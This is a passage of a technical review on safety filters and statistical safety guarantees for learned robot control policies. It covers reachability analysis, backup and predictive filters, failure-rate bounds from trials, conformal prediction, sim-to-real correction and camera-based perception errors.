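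In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use linear programs to certify in advance that the filter's optimisation problem has a solution throughout a region. This works for linear dynamics and affine safety functions, but there is no comparably simple test for curved safety functions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists a fallback for failed optimisation among a filter's requirements, along with fresh state estimates and feasible corrections.

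### The largest safe set and its price

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set instead of asking the engineer to guess it. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes the method as a two-player game, in which the worst possible disturbance pushes the robot out of the safe set and the control tries to keep it in. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if both sides play perfectly. In time steps, a program starts with V₀ = m and repeats

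> Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) }

Each repetition looks one step further ahead. For the robot driving at the wall with perfect brakes, the continuous-time result is V = d − v²/4. When the robot is 2 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second, V is 1, because braking at once would stop it 1 metre from the wall.

The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set. From any of them, some action keeps V at zero or above after every permitted disturbance, so the robot can stay in the set. From a state with negative V, the disturbance can force a violation whatever the robot does, so no control-invariant set contains that state. This argument also holds when the dynamics are nonlinear and the constraint and the set are nonconvex. A filter built on V can run the policy's actions unchanged until the next one would make V negative, then replace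 it with the action that keeps V highest.

The program stores V on a grid, and the memory this takes grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per axis, a six-dimensional grid has 10¹² cells and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per cell. A seven-joint arm needs 10²⁸ cells. Exact methods can handle more dimensions only if the dynamics split into self-contained subsystems.

### Replacing the grid with a network

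A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach, for example, trains one to satisfy the continuous-time version of the equation above at sampled states. The training penalises underestimates and overestimates equally, but an underestimate only makes the filter act unnecessarily, while an overestimate can let the robot enter a state it cannot escape.

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a game in which one aircraft avoids another and the true V is known. DeepReach and a newer variant, MADR, overestimated V at between 34 and 56 percent of states, depending on the method and how the game was formulated. In the three-dimensional version, 400 runs per trained network started from states known to be safe, and the pursuer always turned toward the other aircraft. Collisions occurred in 17.8 percent of runs without a filter, 4.6 percent with the DeepReach filter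 and 9.0 percent with the MADR filter.

Their own method biases the network's errors toward caution. The network can only subtract from the margin m, so V never exceeds m, and training aims to satisfy the equation with a reserve ε. An additional penalty keeps the network from declaring every state unsafe, as it did in a test without the penalty. With this method, the filter prevented every collision in the runs just described. Against a pursuer that followed a learned worst-case strategy, 0.4 percent of runs still ended in a collision, and 7.8 percent did when the same game was written in six dimensions.

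Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their modified equation never overestimates V, but training only approximates that solution. For the trained network, they prove that if the error in the equation is at most δ everywhere over a horizon T, treating every state with a value up to δT as unsafe restores the guarantee. But the δ they obtained from 200,000 random samples holds on only 99 percent of the domain, with 99.9 percent confidence. The result is therefore statistical, and the error in the remaining 1 percent could be any size. They applied the check to systems of up to 13 dimensions, where no grid solution exists for comparison.

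A complete check needs a sound verifier. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on a method that alternates training and verification. That method first learns a network that models the closed-loop dynamics, so the proof applies to that network and not directly to the robot. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) derives two verifiable conditions for a function that rates a state and an action together. A filter can use such a function without a model of the robot.

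He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, learn a function of the same kind. They give no formal guarantee when they learn it through reinforcement learning, because its error may be unbounded. If they learn it from an expert controller and can bound its error, tightening the constraints restores the guarantee.

### Keeping a way out

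An engineer may not need the largest safe set, or any formula for a safe set, if a backup policy can bring the robot to safety. In the Simplex architecture, the oldest arrangement of this sort, a monitor switches control from the untrusted policy to a trusted backup controller before the robot leaves the region where the backup works. Finding that region in advance is again hard when the robot's state has many dimensions.

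*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a filter that checks only the state the robot is about to enter. The filter simulates one step of the learned policy, then a limited number of steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot safely reaches a state where it can remain, the filter accepts the learned action. Otherwise, it uses the backup action.

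Suppose the robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, the time step is 0.1 seconds, and the backup is full braking, which stops the robot in 1 metre. At 1.3 metres from the wall, another step at constant speed would leave 1.1 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter accepts the step. At 1.1 metres, another step would leave only 0.9 metres, so the filter brakes and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

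The proof is by induction. Suppose the backup policy can recover the robot from its current state. If the filter accepts an action, the backup can still recover the robot from the next state. If the filter rejects it, the robot takes the backup action instead, which continues a recovery that already works. The proof holds even when the simulation runs out of time, as long as the filter counts that as a rejection. Bastani therefore has to prove only that the robot can stay at rest, and can train the rest of the backup policy by reinforcement learning.

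Backup barrier functions use the same simulation to adjust the action instead of replacing it. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the barrier as the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup run, or the margin inside the final safe set if that is smaller. For every moment of the run, the action must satisfy a condition that works out as

> ∇h(φ) · Ψ g(x)(u − π_b(x)) ≥ −αh(φ)

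Here φ is the simulated state at that moment, π_b is the backup policy, and the matrix Ψ gives the change in φ per unit of change in the present state. A similar condition covers the end of the run. Because the filter has already computed φ and Ψ, all of these conditions are affine in u, however nonlinear the dynamics and the constraint are. The backup policy's own action makes the left side zero, so it always satisfies the condition.

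That solves both problems with the high-order barrier. The backup policy respects the actuator limits, so a permitted action always exists. A force applied now also affects the simulated positions later, whatever the relative degree. For the robot 2 metres from the wall at 2 metres per second, the backup run ends with a margin of 1 metre. With a gain of 1, the filter requires a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, half of what the high-order barrier required.

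### PS2-RL: learning the way out

A backup filter is only as permissive as its backup policy. If the policy recovers the robot from few states, the filter confines it to those. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train the backup too. Their method, PS2-RL, has three parts:

1. **A certified base set.** Near an equilibrium, the engineer designs a linear controller and proves that it keeps the robot inside a small ellipsoid. This is the only set that needs an explicit certificate.
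2. **A learned recovery policy.** It earns a reward of βᴺ, with β a little below 1, if it reaches the base set in N steps without breaking the rule, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is therefore the one that gets there fastest.
3. **A task policy trained through the filter.** The backup conditions become the final layer of the network, which moves each action to the nearest permitted one while training continues.

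The recovery policy does not have to be proven safe, because the filter simulates it from the robot's current state. With a poor recovery policy, fewer states count as recoverable and the robot has less freedom, but the filter still does not permit unrecoverable states. The theorem holds for any task policy, as long as the robot starts in a recoverable state.

In the harder of two tests, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop while staying below a ceiling of 3 metres. The loop peaked at 3.5 metres, so following it exactly would have broken the limit. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and flew 1,000 episodes with each trained version.

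| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed recovery policy | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| High-order barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Training with a high penalty, no filter | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO, no filter | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The high-order barrier did worst among the filters because it could not tilt the drone to safety. Height must be differentiated more times before the drone's turning rates appear than before its thrust does, so the barrier condition contained only thrust. The learned recovery policy helped most near the ceiling, where it could save the drone from 69.3 percent of the relevant states, compared with 35.5 percent for the hand-designed policy.

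The unfiltered policy with a high penalty tracked the loop better than three of the filtered methods, and its worst violation was 4 millimetres. However, there is no proof that future violations will be as small.

On a three-dimensional driving task, Yun and colleagues compared the recoverable states with the largest control-invariant set from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. With a longer backup run than in the main test, the states recoverable under the learned policy covered 98 percent of that set on the slice they examined. Adding two walls to the quadrotor task raised the number of conditions from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

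The guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics that are affine in the action, or at least a differentiable simulator. The theorem does not cover a gust of wind, a worn motor or an error in the measured height, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware. The filter also checks the backup run at only finitely many moments, so proving safety between them requires a bound on how quickly things can change. On the driving task, model predictive shielding broke the lane limit in 2.2 percent of episodes, so at least one assumption of its safety theorem did not hold there.

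### Planning a new way out at every step

At each step, a predictive safety filter searches for a new plan instead of relying on a fixed backup policy. The plan's first action must be as close as possible to the requested one, its states must all obey the constraints, and it must end in a set where the robot can remain. After the robot takes the first action, the rest of the plan plus one step inside the final set is again a valid plan, so in the model a solution always exists. Engineers call this recursive feasibility. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the idea to autonomous and assisted racing. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that also make the robot converge, which addresses the problem of robots that are safe but stuck.

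When the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear, the search for a plan is no longer a convex problem, and a solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists. If that happens, the robot can follow the rest of its last plan.

The final set is the weak point. Requiring every plan to end at rest is safe but slows the robot, which must always be able to stop within the planning horizon. Researchers therefore use neural networks to learn larger sets. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that an approximate set generally loses the guarantee, even if every state in it is safe. The set bounded by the line d = v/2, discussed earlier, is an example.

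They respond by relaxing the conditions on the set. In their broader classes, the robot may leave the set as long as it can return within a limited number of steps, and the planner requires some state along the plan, not necessarily the last, to lie in the set. If planning fails, the robot carries out a safe abort. This works if the learned set lies inside a suitable control-invariant set, such as the states from which the robot can come to rest. That condition is weaker than invariance of the learned set, but it still has to be proved for the network. In simulations of a six-joint arm, their methods had fewer violations than existing ones, with similar tracking performance. They also ran one of the methods on a real arm.

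### How much performance the filter costs

Kim and colleagues compared how often three backup filters leave a policy's actions unchanged. In one simulated task, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a side pocket. The backup barrier filter left actions unchanged 28.8 percent of the time, and model predictive shielding did so 55.3 percent of the time. Both kept the robot safe by repeatedly sending it back to the pocket, but it never reached the goal.

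The third filter, gatekeeper, let the policy act unchanged 87.5 percent of the time, and the robot reached the goal. Shielding checks whether the backup would work after one more step, whereas gatekeeper searches for the longest time the policy could continue before a successful switch to the backup. For example, a robot that can't get back to the pocket now may be able to reach the goal area in six seconds. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every action that shielding accepts. Both filters make the same safety assumptions, but gatekeeper relies on predicting the obstacle's position further ahead. It also takes longer to compute unless it tests the possible switching times in parallel. The figures are averages over only five runs in a task that suits gatekeeper well.

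Training the policy with the filter in place, called joint training, recovers some of the lost performance. When Yun and colleagues attached their filter to a quadrotor policy trained without it, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 percent worse than with joint training. However, joint training made the policy dependent on the filter, and no episode was safe once they removed it. An engineer who trains this way must treat the filter as part of the policy and make sure that a software fault cannot bypass it.

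Filters that switch abruptly are harder to train with. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, explain that once the backup takes over, the executed action no longer depends on what the policy requested, so the policy gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. They blend the two actions instead:

> u = (1 − λ) · requested action + λ · safe action

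The weight λ on the safe action grows from 0 to 1 as the safety margin shrinks, while random exploration fades. Training is smoother, and the method worked on a real cart balancing a pole. But the formula for λ is designed only to limit the probability of an unsafe action, and it only approximates how the margin varies between the requested action and the safe one. A mixture of a safe action and an unsafe one is not necessarily safe. If the requested action passes a pillar on the left and the safe action passes it on the right, an even blend may drive the robot into the pillar.

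## Estimating the probability of failure from trials

The proofs described so far need either a model of the robot or a reliable bound on its behavior. For a humanoid on soft ground or an arm handling cloth, neither may be available. In such cases, an engineer can run the policy many times and count how often it violates the constraint. These trials can put an upper bound on the probability that a run violates the constraint, but they can't prove that a hard constraint always holds.

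The shape of the constraint hardly matters when estimating the probability of failure from trials, because a program only has to check whether each recorded run violated the constraint. This check is as easy for a round pillar as for a flat wall. The size of the network and the number of joints don't affect the calculation either. The reliability of the estimate depends mainly on how the engineer chooses the runs.

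### What a series of safe runs proves

Let p be the probability that a run breaks the rule, when chance decides the starting state and the disturbances in the same way each time. The probability that n independent runs are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were larger than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), this would be less than 5 percent. After n safe runs, the engineer can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that

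> p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Safe runs, no failures | Upper limit on p | Time at 10 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 3 minutes |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8 minutes |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.4 hours |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 14 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 347 days |

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robotics studies use only 20 to 40 hardware trials. Even if all 40 trials are safe, the true failure rate could still be 7 percent.

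The 95 percent confidence level describes the test procedure, which would pass at most one in twenty of the policies that fail more often than the limit. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent takes only 2.3 times as many runs, but making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

If some runs fail, the Clopper-Pearson bound replaces the formula 3/n. It is the largest failure probability p at which that few failures or fewer would still have a 5 percent chance. One failure in 500 runs gives a limit of 0.95 percent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound for policies that a vendor supplies as a sealed program. It counts an unfinished task as a failure, because otherwise a policy could look safe by ending every episode early. It also adds noise to the policy's observations and actions and computes a separate bound for each combination of noise levels. With 100 combinations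 at 95 percent confidence, up to five of the bounds may be wrong on average. To be 95 percent confident in all 100, an engineer can use 99.95 percent for each, which raises the limit with no failures from 3/n to 7.6/n.

### Five thousand episodes on a simulated moon

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot with an arm on its back, which has to walk to a target and reach it under lunar gravity. They set three hard constraints: only the feet may touch anything, the body may not tilt past 90 degrees, and no foot may hit the ground too hard. The robot broke none of them in 5,000 simulated ten-second episodes.

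If the episodes are independent, the chance of a violation is below 0.06 percent per episode, with 95 percent confidence. This limit applies to easy rough terrain in this simulator and doesn't cover the steepest craters, where the arm's average position error rose from about 3 centimetres to 13. Each episode lasts ten seconds. If every ten seconds carried an independent risk of 0.06 percent, the chance of at least one violation in an hour would be 19 percent.

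"Hard" here describes the training, in which violating a constraint cancels all later reward. Violating a soft constraint cancels it only with some probability, and the policy did violate soft constraints, exceeding its speed limit of 0.25 metres per second 11.58 percent of the time. The farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, so to reach them without speeding, the robot had to move at the limit for the whole episode.

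### Conformal prediction

Counting failures ignores how close each run came to failing. Conformal prediction instead gives every run a score and finds a value that the next score will probably not exceed. For an arm that follows planned paths, the score could be the largest distance between the hand's planned and actual positions.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the method. The engineer records the scores of K calibration runs, sorts them from smallest to largest, and takes the one with rank

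> p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where δ is the permitted error and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The score of a new run is at most this value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 199 calibration runs and an error of 5 percent, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest score is 12 millimetres, the planner should keep the hand 12 millimetres away from obstacles of any shape, provided that the new paths don't change the errors.

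The proof assumes only that every ordering of the 200 runs is equally likely, a property called exchangeability. Independent runs from the same distribution have this property, but full independence isn't necessary. The new run is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200, so its chance of being among the 190 smallest is 190/200. For an error probability of δ, the method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ calibration runs, which is 19 for 5 percent and 999,999 for one in a million.

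The 95 percent is an average over both the calibration runs and the new run. If many engineers each recorded 199 runs, computed a threshold and then did one more run, about 95 percent of them would find the new score within their threshold. The true success rate of any one engineer's threshold may be lower than 95 percent. When scores vary continuously, this rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 190 and 10, and in one calibration set out of twenty it is about 92 percent or lower. Using the 195th smallest score as the threshold instead gives a true rate of at least 95 percent in 97 percent of calibration sets.

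This also explains why two correct calculations can give different limits. A new run has at most a 0.5 percent chance of scoring worse than all 199 earlier ones, yet the zero-failure bound for 199 safe runs is 1.5 percent. The 0.5 percent figure is an average over calibration sets, while the 1.5 percent bound holds with 95 percent confidence. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) explicitly connects the two calculations by setting the conformal error to (k + 1)/(N + 1) when k of N calibration runs are unsafe.

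Guarantees also differ in which event the probability refers to. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates an alarm on successful runs. Its guarantee limits how often the alarm goes off during a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failures the alarm misses.

### Fitting and testing on the same samples

The bounds above assume that the policy or certificate was fixed before the test. The scenario approach covers the case in which an engineer fits something to the samples. Take a polynomial barrier function with ten unknown coefficients. Its conditions are linear in the coefficients, however curved the function is in the state, if the engineer requires the rate condition at every sampled state. A convex solver can then choose the coefficients so that all N samples satisfy the conditions. For a convex problem with d unknowns, the probability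 that more than a fraction ε of all states break the conditions is at most

> the sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i)

With d = 1 this is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the same expression as for N safe runs. At ε = 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, a fixed candidate needs 299 samples, and one with ten fitted coefficients needs about 1,570. But the result applies to states, not runs. A robot passes through many states in a run and may spend most of its time in the 1 percent of states where the conditions fail.

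PAC-Bayes bounds allow the engineer to train a whole neural policy on the runs that also certify it. They apply to a policy whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q, and charge for how far training has moved Q from a distribution P fixed beforehand. If n runs are all safe, a standard version limits the failure rate to roughly

> (KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/0.05)) / n

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures that distance. For 5,000 runs and a divergence of 20, the limit is 0.56 percent, about nine times the limit from 5,000 fresh runs.

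### Testing every update during training

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) try to keep the failure rate under a limit throughout training. They constrain the expected value of some function of the whole episode to be zero or less. The function can add up costs. It can also equal −δ for a safe episode and 1 − δ for an unsafe one, and the constraint then means that the robot stays in the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The safe set can have any shape.

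At each update, the standard algorithm PPO proposes a change ξ to the network's weights. The program estimates V and its gradient from new runs and accepts the change if

> αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)|ξ|² ≤ 0

If the change fails this test, the program replaces it with the nearest one that passes. If no change passes, the program moves the weights in the direction that reduces V fastest. The test closely resembles the barrier condition, with −V in place of h and the network's weights in place of the robot's state. The last term limits long steps, over which the gradient is unreliable.

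Mestres and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is safe, V stays below a small positive number through K updates with high probability. The proof assumes that the gradient varies smoothly, the steps are short, some change always passes the test, and the estimates are bounded and have limited bias. The guarantee also requires a great many runs. The policy network for one of their humanoid tasks has about 164,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. If each component of the gradient estimate can be as large as 1, keeping the gradient's sampling error below 0.1 through all of the roughly 6,000 updates, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 800 million runs per update, whereas they used 4,096 parallel simulations.

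They also replaced the all-or-nothing function, which tended to stall learning, with a cost for each unsafe step. If these costs are added up without discounting, the constraint still limits the chance of an unsafe episode to δ, which was 10 percent for the humanoid. In training, however, they discounted later costs by 1 percent per step. By their formula, this multiplies the limit by about 30 for a ten-second episode of 500 steps, raising it to about 300 percent, which guarantees nothing. They could restore the original limit by making the constraint 30 times stricter.

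The method still worked well in simulation. A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk while keeping its base at least 0.67 metres high, to squat without dropping below 0.4 metres, and to crawl with its base and head below 0.2 metres. A small Crazyflie drone learned to stay 0.1 metres away from moving obstacles, with δ set to 5 percent. Over five training runs per task, the policies violated the constraints in far fewer episodes than those trained with plain PPO. In the squatting task, a penalty for violations did about as well once its weight was tuned, but the right weight depends heavily on the task. The policies then ran on the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles. Mestres and colleagues don't report how many hardware trials they ran, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate of the real robots. They acknowledge that their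 experiments don't meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) constrain the highest cost at any step of an episode. They limit the mean of this highest cost plus a multiple of its variance, and a general inequality then bounds the share of episodes that exceed the limit. They consider a hard guarantee at every step intractable without a model.

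### Shared conditions and repeated attempts

Running more trials doesn't help much if they share conditions. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared setups, operators or continuous operation. Suppose an engineer runs 500 trials in ten rooms, 50 in each, and the lighting in a room decides whether the policy works. The engineer has effectively run ten trials, and the upper limit on the failure probability is 26 percent instead of 0.6 percent. A cautious remedy is to count rooms instead of runs. The problem is easier to avoid in simulation. For example, GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a new random state before each episode.

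Choosing a policy by its test results also invalidates the bound. A policy that fails in 5 percent of runs has a 4.8 percent chance of completing 59 runs without a failure and being wrongly certified as failing in less than 5 percent. If an engineer tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one is wrongly certified is 63 percent. The engineer can test the chosen policy again on new runs, or split the 5 percent error probability among the 20 candidates, which raises the number of runs for each from 59 to 117. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good invalidates the bound for a similar reason.

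Some newer tests remain valid however often the engineer checks the results. They work like a series of bets against a proposed failure rate m. The engineer starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each run being safe, at odds that would be fair if the failure rate were m. If the failure rate is m, the wealth has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the engineer can reject m if the wealth gets there. Staking everything multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m) after each safe run and reduces it to zero after a failure. For m = 1 percent, the wealth then reaches 20 after 299 safe runs, the same number as in the zero-failure bound. Staking less means more runs are needed, but some wealth remains after a failure.

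*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses such bets to approve an unlimited series of policy updates. Successive stages get 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the permitted error, and these shares add up to 1. Each test uses recordings of the current, safe policy, so the robot doesn't have to run the new one. Recordings get more weight if they contain actions that the new policy would also tend to take. The new policy must be trained and chosen without using those recordings or the results of earlier tests on them.

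The weights are products over time steps, so they can become very large. If the new policy is 1 percent more likely than the current one to take each recorded action, a run of 500 steps gets a weight of about 145. The method therefore suits policies that differ little from the current one. It also bounds only the average discounted cost, so it has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Many simulated runs and a few real ones

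Millions of runs in a simulator with the wrong friction say little about the real floor. Badithela and colleagues correct for such errors by repeating a small number of real trials in the simulator, with the same objects in the same positions. Their estimate is

> average over all simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 percent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 44 times in simulation and 40 times in reality. The correction is −8 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 82 percent. If the simulator usually predicts the real outcome, the differences between paired outcomes vary little, and the confidence interval is narrower than it would be with real trials alone. In tests, this method saved 20 to 25 percent of the hardware trials, though in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

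The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) does not need matched pairs. It uses simulators only to guide how much to bet, and wealth changes only after real trials, so a poor simulator can make the interval wider but not invalid. On average, its intervals were 52 percent narrower than those from other methods, and 32 percent narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

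These reductions in real runs apply to estimates of average performance and don't help with very rare failures. When every real run is safe, the best possible bet stakes everything each time, which gives the zero-failure bound again. No simulator can improve on that bet, so this method still needs about three million real runs, all safe, to bound the failure probability at one in a million.

Another approach bounds the simulator's error directly. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates a bound on this error for each state and action, and the bound holds over the whole state space with a stated probability. The bound depends on a Lipschitz constant, as do the sample-based proofs discussed earlier.

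### People who react, and starts that always fail

People change their behaviour when the robot does. An engineer may record how pedestrians walk around a slow car, use conformal prediction to bound how far they stray from their predicted paths, and then let the car drive faster. The pedestrians react differently to the faster car, so the old recordings are not exchangeable with the new runs.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin for this. After each update, the new safety radius is the conformal threshold from the latest recordings plus β times the size of the change in the car's planned actions, where β is a bound on how strongly people can react. In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the target was for predictions to hold in 90 percent of runs. When the threshold was recalculated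 without the margin, the share of runs in which they held fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. With the margin, the share stayed on target, and the radius settled at about 0.78 metres.

In a second test with six drones, every method avoided all collisions, probably because the other drones had learned to keep out of the way. The guarantee depends on β, which a known formula gives for the simulated pedestrian. For real people, someone has to estimate β, and the estimate may not hold for a child running after a ball. The first policy must also be safe, which the engineer can usually arrange by starting with a very large radius.

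As with expected-cost budgets, an average over starting states can hide some from which the robot always crashes. If such states make up 0.03 percent of the test starts, a policy has a 22 percent chance of completing 5,000 runs without a failure. The limit of 0.06 percent would be correct but of little use to someone whose robot regularly starts from one of those states. Lindemann and colleagues note that no method can give a separate guarantee for every possible input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of inputs.

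An engineer can divide the starts into groups and test each group separately. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.06 percent in each of ten groups takes about 50,000 runs, and more are needed to be 95 percent confident in all ten results at once. The original runs may be enough if the engineer knows roughly how the robot's real starts will differ from the test starts. If no start is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, and nothing else changes, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test. After 5,000 safe runs, that gives a limit of 0.6 percent.

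## Policies that act from camera images

An engineer can't prove something about a closed loop without knowing what the policy receives in each state. A policy that takes positions and speeds receives the state itself. Many newer policies take camera images instead, and an image depends on the lighting and everything else in view as well as on the robot's position. Nobody has a formula that gives the image for every state of a real kitchen, so the engineer can't work out which action the policy will take in each state, or which state will follow.

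Allowing every pixel to vary within a range doesn't supply that link. Suppose a thin black pole stands in front of a white wall, and the robot moves so that the pole shifts by its own width in the picture. Some pixels turn from black to white and others from white to black. Any pixel ranges that include both pictures also include an all-white picture. A proof over those ranges would therefore require the policy to avoid the pole even when the picture doesn't show it.

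The robot also has to recognise the constraint in the camera image. The formal specifications that Manganaris and colleagues survey start from a function that labels each state, for example as "in the conference room". A robot with only a camera has no such function until someone trains a network to recognise the room, and that network can mislabel states.

### Enlarging the constraint by the camera's error

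One remedy is to estimate positions from the image and widen the safety margin by the largest possible error, as for any other sensor. If a robot's hand must stay at least 5 centimetres from a glass and the estimate can be wrong by up to 2 centimetres, the filter has to keep the estimated distance above 7 centimetres. At an estimated distance of 12 centimetres, a barrier filter with a gain of 1 per second then limits the approach speed to 5 centimetres per second, compared with 7 if the estimate were exact.

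If someone is carrying the glass at up to 5 centimetres per second and the camera system updates its position every quarter of a second, the glass can move 1.25 centimetres between updates. That leaves a margin of 3.75 centimetres, so the gap may close at no more than 3.75 centimetres per second. The glass alone could close it at 5 centimetres per second, so the hand has to retreat at 1.25 centimetres per second.

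For a flat wall, subtracting the position error from the distance is enough. For a curved constraint, the direction that leads away from danger also depends on the position, so the camera's error makes the effect of each action uncertain. Take the round pillar with a radius of 1 metre and h = |s|² − 1, and let the estimated position ŝ be wrong by up to ε. A sufficient condition on the velocity u is

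> 2ŝ · u − 2ε|u| ≥ −α[(|ŝ| − ε)² − 1]

The right-hand side uses the smallest value h could have, and the term 2ε|u| covers the error in the gradient of h. With a gain of 1 and an estimated distance of 20 centimetres from the pillar, allowing for an error of up to 5 centimetres lowers the permitted speed straight towards the pillar from 18 to 13 centimetres per second.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced barrier conditions of this kind. These conditions turn the filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is still convex. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combined them with backup policies and tested the result on a Segway with a stereo camera.

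A valid bound on the error is hard to find. The 2020 paper relates the worst-case error to how densely the training data cover the states. This requires a limit on how fast the error can change between samples, as do the sample-based proofs described earlier. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) treats the error as an unknown function of the state, because a fixed bound can fail on images unlike the training data. The system that Agarwal (2026) describes in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* located obstacle centres with a median error of 2.1 centimetres on one benchmark, but a median cannot serve as a bound because half the errors were at least that large.

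### Spilling and toppling

A rule such as not spilling sweets from an open bag can't be expressed as a margin in centimetres. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use two learned functions in place of explicit formulas. A world model compresses each image into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how an action changes it. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is negative if something has already spilled. They then apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to the latent state, with ℓ(z) as the safety margin and the world model in place of the equations of motion. As before, a negative value V means the robot can no longer avoid the failure. When the predicted next value falls to a small positive threshold, the filter switches to a learned safety policy.

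The first test of the latent filter used a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, where it was possible to compute exactly which states were safe. The filter wrongly marked 0.3 percent of states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. The learned safety policy avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where an exact controller could.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them, though it could touch and tilt them. In one recorded failure, V turned negative halfway through, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only after they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the number in which a block toppled from 18 (36 percent) to 10 (20 percent) and raised safe task success from 64 to 80 percent. A difference of this size could still be due to chance.

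Nakamura and colleagues used the filter on a real arm with a diffusion policy, which produces motions by refining random noise. They had deliberately trained this policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it had learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 percent, which corresponds to a drop from 11 of 15 runs to 4 of 15. In all but one of the remaining failures, less than 5 percent of the sweets fell out. The filter did not interfere with a well-trained diffusion policy.

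These results are empirical and do not prove safety. Reinforcement learning only approximates V, and this version of the reachability equation averages over possible next states instead of taking the worst. Nakamura and colleagues note that even with an exact solution, any assurance would be relative to what the world model and the classifier had learned from their training data. Follow-up work has extended the method without removing this limit. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify at run time, with an image, which failure to avoid. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies latent filters to obstacle avoidance on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

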